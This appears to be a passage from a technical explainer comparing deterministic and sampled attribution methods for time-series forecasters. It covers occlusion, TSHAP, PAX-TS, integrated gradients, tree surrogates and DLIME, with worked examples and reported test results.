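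*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on synthetic data in which two inputs were noisy copies of one signal. Its scores show how much each input reduces the forecast's squared error, so they can be calculated only once the outcome is known. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, hiding them one at a time credited the pair with 50 per cent of the accuracy the model lost when both were hidden, while sampled Shapley values credited the pair with 104 per cent. When the correlation was 0.20, the methods did not clearly differ.

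Occlusion is still the right choice for some questions. An operator who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails during segment 3 needs the occlusion drop of 3, not the Shapley value of 1.5, provided the replacement value is the one the system would use for missing data.

### One window against the rest of the series

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, combine occlusion with its opposite. For a window w of consecutive steps, the score is

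φ(w) = ½ ( f(all visible) − f(w hidden) ) + ½ ( f(only w visible) − f(all hidden) )

The first half is how much the model's output drops when w is hidden in the full series, and the second half is how much it rises when w is revealed in a fully hidden series. This is the two-player Shapley formula that TimeSHAP uses for pruning, with the window as one player and everything outside it as the other.

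For segment 3 of the example, the score is ½(19 − 16) + ½(10 − 10) = 1.5. The scores for the four segments are 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the same as their ordinary Shapley values. The two always match when interactions involve at most two segments, because the formula then gives each segment half of every interaction it takes part in. Scoring d segments takes 2d + 2 forecasts, or 98 for 48 segments.

Averaging the two halves hides whether the segments complement or duplicate each other. When the effect requires both segments 3 and 4, the drop is 3 and the rise is 0. When either segment alone is enough, the drop is 0 and the rise is 3. The average is 1.5 in both cases. Reporting the halves separately would show the difference without any extra forecasts.

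#### Sliding the window

TSHAP slides its window along the series instead of using fixed segments. It divides each window's score by the window's length, then gives each time step the average over all the windows that contain it. This spreads the effect of a single reading over its neighbours. Suppose one reading adds 4 to the forecast and no other reading matters. With a window of five steps that moves one step at a time, that reading scores 0.8 and its neighbours on each side score 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16. These nine scores add up to 4.

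A variant called TSHAP ROI (regions of interest) reduces the spread. It keeps windows whose absolute score is at least about a tenth of the largest, joins neighbouring ones into regions, recalculates a score for each region and sets everything else to zero.

To save time, TSHAP can also move the window several steps at once and interpolate the scores in between. Le Nguyen and Ifrim set the window to 10 per cent of the series and moved it five steps at a time. This works for a series of 200 steps, where the window covers 20. In a 24-step series, the window would cover only two steps, so three of every five readings would never be hidden or revealed separately from the rest. One of their test datasets, Chinatown, has 24-step series, and TSHAP ROI scored almost zero on it. When explaining a 24-hour forecasting window, it is better to move TSHAP's window one step at a time.

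#### Test results

Le Nguyen and Ifrim first tested the method on synthetic series containing two stretches of sine waves. They wrote a model that counts the cycles in each stretch instead of training one, so they knew which steps it used and could assign the correct scores. The table shows the results for classification, including F1, which combines the share of marked steps that are correct with the share of relevant steps found.

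| Method | Cosine similarity to the correct scores | F1 | Seconds for 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.906 | 0.646 | 5.95 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.851 | 5.95 |
| Occlusion, ten segments | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.39 |
| Sampled Shapley values, ten segments | 0.801 | 0.742 | 7.86 |

Occlusion and sampled Shapley values performed almost equally well with the same number of segments. TSHAP's higher cosine similarity therefore probably comes from the sliding window more than from the Shapley formula. A sliding-window version of KernelSHAP scored 0.909, which supports this.

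TSHAP was tested on five real classification datasets by replacing the highest-scoring tenth of each series with zeros and measuring the change in the predicted probability. TSHAP with sliding windows had the best average change, 0.213, compared with 0.123 for occlusion and 0.027 for random scores. But on the Wine dataset, its change was only 0.059, compared with 0.154 for random scores. The experiments did not include any forecasting models.

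### Changing readings slightly

*PAX-TS* nudges each reading up and down by fixed percentages instead of hiding it. To avoid creating a spike, it also changes the readings nearby. For a change centred on step t, reading xᵢ becomes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · (1 + α · exp(−s((i − t)/w)²) · aᵢ)

for steps within w of t, and stays the same elsewhere. The factor aᵢ, the smaller of xᵢ and xₜ divided by the larger, reduces the change where the two readings differ a lot. In the experiments, w was 2, s was 1, and α took the six values ±1, ±5 and ±10 per cent.

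In a flat series of 100s, α = 10 per cent raises the central reading to 110, the readings on either side of it to 107.8, and the next pair out to 103.7. PAX-TS then calculates the change ratio by dividing the change in some property of the forecast by the distance between the altered and original series. With Euclidean distance, that distance is 15.8, so if the maximum of the forecast rises by 3, the ratio is 0.19. The score is the average ratio over the six values of α, with the sign reversed for downward changes.

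The user can choose which property of the forecast to explain, such as its maximum, its mean or its value at a particular hour. PAX-TS can also change the mean, variance or trend of the whole input. Scoring every step of a 20-step window takes 121 forecasts, including the original, while testing every possible mask would take 1,048,576. By these scores, the most accurate forecaster on monthly rainfall data relied on readings from 12 months earlier, while a much less accurate one relied almost entirely on the latest reading.

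These scores are local slopes, so they can miss large effects. Suppose a forecast rises by 5 megawatts when the temperature exceeds 30 degrees, and the reading is 34. Lowering the reading by 10 per cent gives 30.6, which is still above 30, so the forecast stays the same and the reading scores 0. Replacing the reading with an average of 20 would lower the forecast by 5 megawatts. Percentage changes also depend on the units, because 10 per cent of 20 degrees Celsius is 2 degrees, but 29 if the same temperature is measured in kelvins. The formula is meant for positive series.

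Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues compared PAX-TS with sampled Shapley values, using the same number of forecasts for each. They planted signals in two inputs, centred on steps 9 and 17. On average, PAX-TS located the signals at steps 9.4 and 15.2, while the Shapley values located them at 9.4 and 16.4.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also uses slopes, but it collects them along a path from a baseline series to the original one. With b as the baseline, the score of reading i is

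(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

The software moves the whole series from b to x in small steps, calculates the gradient at each point and averages the gradients. The points are fixed in advance, so nothing is random. The method needs access to the gradients, which a neural network provides but a web interface or a decision tree does not.

In the four-segment example, each z can now take any value from 0 to 1. All four equal α along the path, so the slope for segment 3 is 3z₄ = 3α, which averages 1.5. The scores are again 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5. With only four points, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, segments 3 and 4 would each score 1.875 and the total would be 9.75 instead of 9. A gap between the total and the actual change in the forecast is therefore a sign that the calculation needs more points.

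Integrated gradients scores also depend on how the model behaves between the baseline and the original series. If the interaction were 3z₃z₄² instead of 3z₃z₄, no masked forecast would change, because each z is either 0 or 1 in a mask. All mask-based methods would therefore still give segments 3 and 4 equal scores, but integrated gradients would give them scores of 1 and 2.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, tested integrated gradients, a deterministic method, on the pretrained forecaster MOMENT. They replaced the highest-scoring readings with the dataset's mean and measured the share of forecast steps that changed substantially and changed more than when they replaced control readings. Across four datasets, this share was 49 to 84 per cent for integrated gradients, 44 to 99 per cent for TimeSHAP and 7 to 17 per cent for random scores. Integrated gradients took 52 to 259 seconds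 and was slower than TimeSHAP on every dataset.

### Explaining a simpler model instead

Exact Shapley values take little computation for decision trees. A tree that adds 3 when segments 3 and 4 are both visible needs only two splits, and no other segment affects its output. Even if the window has 48 segments, the tree's Shapley values depend only on the four combinations of segments 3 and 4 being visible or hidden. Tree SHAP uses this structure to calculate exact values in polynomial time. For a model made of many trees, it adds up each segment's scores from the individual trees.

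*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) uses Tree SHAP to explain any forecaster for a single series. It trains XGBoost to reproduce the forecasts the forecaster would have made at many points in the past, then applies Tree SHAP to the trained model. The inputs to XGBoost are quantities people can understand, such as sales three days ago, a rolling maximum, the day of the week or whether the day is a holiday. The explanation therefore scores these quantities instead of segments.

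Traditional forecasters such as exponential smoothing have to be refitted at each point in the past, so the surrogate learns from a series of slightly different models. When forecasting several steps ahead, it also uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs, so errors can build up.

Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, trained a similar surrogate to imitate AutoGluon, which combines many forecasters. They used daily sales for 70 store departments and added an artificial price effect of known size. The attributions had a correlation of 0.961 with this effect. The surrogate imitated AutoGluon less accurately when sales were hard to predict, so explanations were least reliable where forecasts were poor. Zhao and Ma call the attributions stable but report no repeated runs. Training a surrogate can involve random draws, so a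 fair test of stability would retrain it for each run.

A surrogate that closely imitates the forecasts may not use the same inputs as the forecaster. If the forecaster relies on the latest reading, and the average of the last three readings is almost identical, the trees may use the average instead. Tree SHAP will then explain the trees exactly, but the explanation will be wrong for the forecaster.

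Zhao and Ma also describe an optional correction, without theoretical support, that rescales the scores to match the original forecast. It can reverse the sign of every score. For example, if the baseline is 100, the surrogate predicts 102 and AutoGluon predicts 96, the correction multiplies every score by −4/2 = −2, so scores that explained a higher forecast now explain a lower one.

A forecaster designed for explanation does not need a surrogate. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHAPformer, which can forecast from any subset of its inputs by adjusting which ones the network attends to. It explains its forecasts in less than a second, without sampling. SHAPformer is useful for someone choosing a new forecaster but cannot explain one already in use.

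### Using past data instead of random samples

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) keeps LIME's linear surrogate but replaces its random samples with training data. It starts with each training record as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It then cuts the resulting tree where the gap between successive merges is largest. To explain a new case, it finds the nearest training record and fits a linear model to that record's cluster.

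Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on the prediction for one patient, for each combination of three medical datasets and two models. The average Jaccard distance between runs was 0 for DLIME, which is deterministic by design, and between 9 and 58 per cent for LIME. The experiment did not test accuracy.

Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model badly where there are few training records. The hepatitis dataset, for example, has 80 usable records and 20 features. Splitting the 64 training records into two clusters left at least one cluster with 32 or fewer records for estimating about 20 coefficients. The clusters can also be too broad. Every record in a cluster gets the same coefficients unless the fit gives more weight to records near the one being explained.

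With time series, DLIME also could not reliably identify which of several neighbouring readings the forecaster uses, because it fits a linear model to real past windows and has no random masks to separate the readings' effects. Its explanation would be the same on every run but could change a lot after a few new windows were added to the training data.

### Comparing the answers

The methods differ most when an effect depends on several segments at once. The last column of the table shows how each method divides an interaction c·z₂z₃z₄, which adds c only when segments 2, 3 and 4 are all visible. For the methods that use slopes, the formulas also apply to values of z between 0 and 1.

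| Method | Forecasts for d segments | Scores in the four-segment example | Scores of segments 2, 3 and 4 for the three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | c/3 each |
| Equal-weight linear fit to all masks | 2ᵈ | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | c/4 each |
| Occlusion | d + 1 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | c each |
| TSHAP formula | 2d + 2 | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | c/2 each |
| One fixed order and its reverse | 2d | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | c/2, 0, c/2 |
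| Slopes at the original window | 6d + 1 with six scale factors | 4, 2, 3, 3 | c each |
| Integrated gradients | a gradient at each point on the path | 4, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | c/3 each |

Tree SHAP would match the exact Shapley values if its surrogate reproduced every masked forecast. DLIME has no entry because its scores depend on the training data.

TSHAP's c/2 is correct for a game in which segment 2 is one player and the rest of the window is the other, because the effect needs both players and each gets half. But each segment's score comes from a different two-player game, so the scores do not have to add up to the total effect. Here they total 1.5c, although the interaction adds only c.

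This can change the ranking. If c is 3, each of the three segments scores 1 with ordinary Shapley values and 1.5 with TSHAP. A separate segment that always adds 1.2 therefore ranks above them with ordinary Shapley values but below them with TSHAP. TSHAP's ranking suits someone checking one period against everything else, but someone dividing the forecast among all the segments needs ordinary Shapley values.

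When the segments do not overlap, the sum of the TSHAP scores can reveal interactions among three or more segments without extra computation. If the scores do not add up to the difference between the all-visible and all-hidden forecasts, there must be at least one such interaction. A matching sum is weaker evidence that there are none, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

The scores from a fixed order and its reverse always add up to the right total, but segment 3 scores zero in this example because it comes in the middle. Fixing the order makes the scores repeatable, just as fixing a seed does. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues measured the errors that a single order and its reverse can produce, treating each reading of each variable as a separate segment. The scores were exact for a linear forecaster. For five of their six neural networks, the typical error was between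 6 and 24 per cent of the size of the scores, and for the sixth it was 175 per cent.

Their method draws several orders at random, and they also report how repeatable its results are. With 32 pairs of orders and eight seeds, the importance of the top variable over time stayed close to a high-precision reference in eight of nine cases. The exception was the same network, a transformer that forecasts exchange rates. Sampling showed that its scores were uncertain, which a single fixed order would not have shown.

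### What repeatable scores can hide

A deterministic method makes auditing easier. Anyone with the model, the window and the settings can recompute the scores without a seed or a record of the masks. If two charts differ, the model, the window or a setting must differ too. Comparisons between two versions of a forecaster contain no sampling noise, and nobody can get a preferred answer just by rerunning the explainer.

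But repeatable scores can be inaccurate, as with the K-Means background data. NVExplain is an extreme example, which scores past readings by how much the network's internal representation changes as the window moves forward. Its printed formula adds zero or a positive amount for each step further back in time, so it ranks the readings in the same order for every window and every model. If the code follows the formula, a fixed ranking did better than integrated gradients on three of the four datasets in the test by Li and colleagues.

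The choice of replacement values can affect an explanation more than sampling does. Suppose a forecast adds 2 for each degree of temperature and 3 for each unit of wind speed. The temperature is 25 and its average is 20, while the wind speed is 10 and its average is 2. Replacing each input with zero gives temperature a score of 50 and wind speed a score of 30. Replacing each with its average gives them scores of 10 and 24. Both choices give the same scores on every run, but only the first ranks temperature above wind speed.

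Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that the accuracy of TSHAP's scores depended heavily on the replacement values. On their synthetic classification data, the cosine similarity between TSHAP's scores and the correct ones was 0.906 with values taken from the training series, 0.708 with the average training series and −0.174 with zeros. Zeros were not neutral for real classifiers either, since 42 of 49 trained on different datasets classified a series of only zeros with more than 95 per cent confidence.

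One recommendation is to choose background data for which the model's average output matches the value the forecast is being compared with. For example, to explain why a forecast is 900 megawatts and not 800, an analyst would use past windows for which the model forecasts about 800, and keep the same windows for every run.

The effect can be small. When Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues replaced hidden readings with values from other windows instead of the mean, the average position of the important readings moved by at most 1.4 steps in a 24-step window.

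Replacement values can also determine which method wins a comparison. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues removed readings in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. When they replaced the removed readings with the mean, their Shapley rankings beat PAX-TS in 24 of 27 runs. When they used estimates based on the remaining readings, the Shapley rankings won in only 3. A claim that one deterministic method is more faithful than another should therefore hold under more than one replacement rule.

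### Varying the settings deliberately

A deterministic method has no spread between runs, so the analyst has to change the settings to see how much the scores depend on them. The position of the segment borders is a good setting to change first. Suppose a forecast rises by 6 only when steps 12 and 13 are both visible, and the window has 24 steps in segments of six. A border falls between the two steps, so the segments on either side each get a Shapley value of 3. Moving all the borders by two steps puts both steps in one segment, which then gets the full 6. The table divides each segment's score equally among its steps.

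| Steps | Original borders | Moved by 2 steps | Moved by 4 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 9–10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11–14 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 15–16 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 17–18 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The average is highest at steps 11 to 14, around the two readings that matter, although no single version locates the effect precisely. Comparing single steps makes sense because the segments differ between versions.

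The same approach works for replacement values. Combining three border positions with three replacements, such as the mean, linear interpolation and the same hours a week earlier, gives nine explanations, which take about 100 forecasts in total with the TSHAP formula. TSHAP users should also try several window lengths and, if they have enough compute, move the window one step at a time. The main setting to vary is the baseline for integrated gradients and the list of input features for a tree surrogate.

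As with a list of seeds, the analyst should choose these settings in advance, then report how many versions support each conclusion. If segment 1 ranks first in all nine, the result does not depend on these choices. If it ranks first in only five, the analyst should report which settings change the answer. The range across the nine versions is not a confidence interval, because the versions are not a random sample of possible settings. A setting that is part of the question, such as the replacement value in the sensor failure example, should stay the same in every version.

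Retraining can still change the explanation. The abstract of *ShapTime* describes its explanations as "relatively stable", based on Zhang's finding that similar models gave similar results. Different types of model sometimes gave different results. On solar power data, XGBoost relied most on the first period and a recurrent network on the sixth. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues also repeated their experiment on two copies of one signal, this time using exact Shapley values for whole variables. The split of credit between the copies still varied considerably from seed to seed, and the explainer cannot have caused this variation because it used every mask.

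A deterministic explainer makes this variation cheaper to measure, because one explanation of each retrained model is enough instead of ten.
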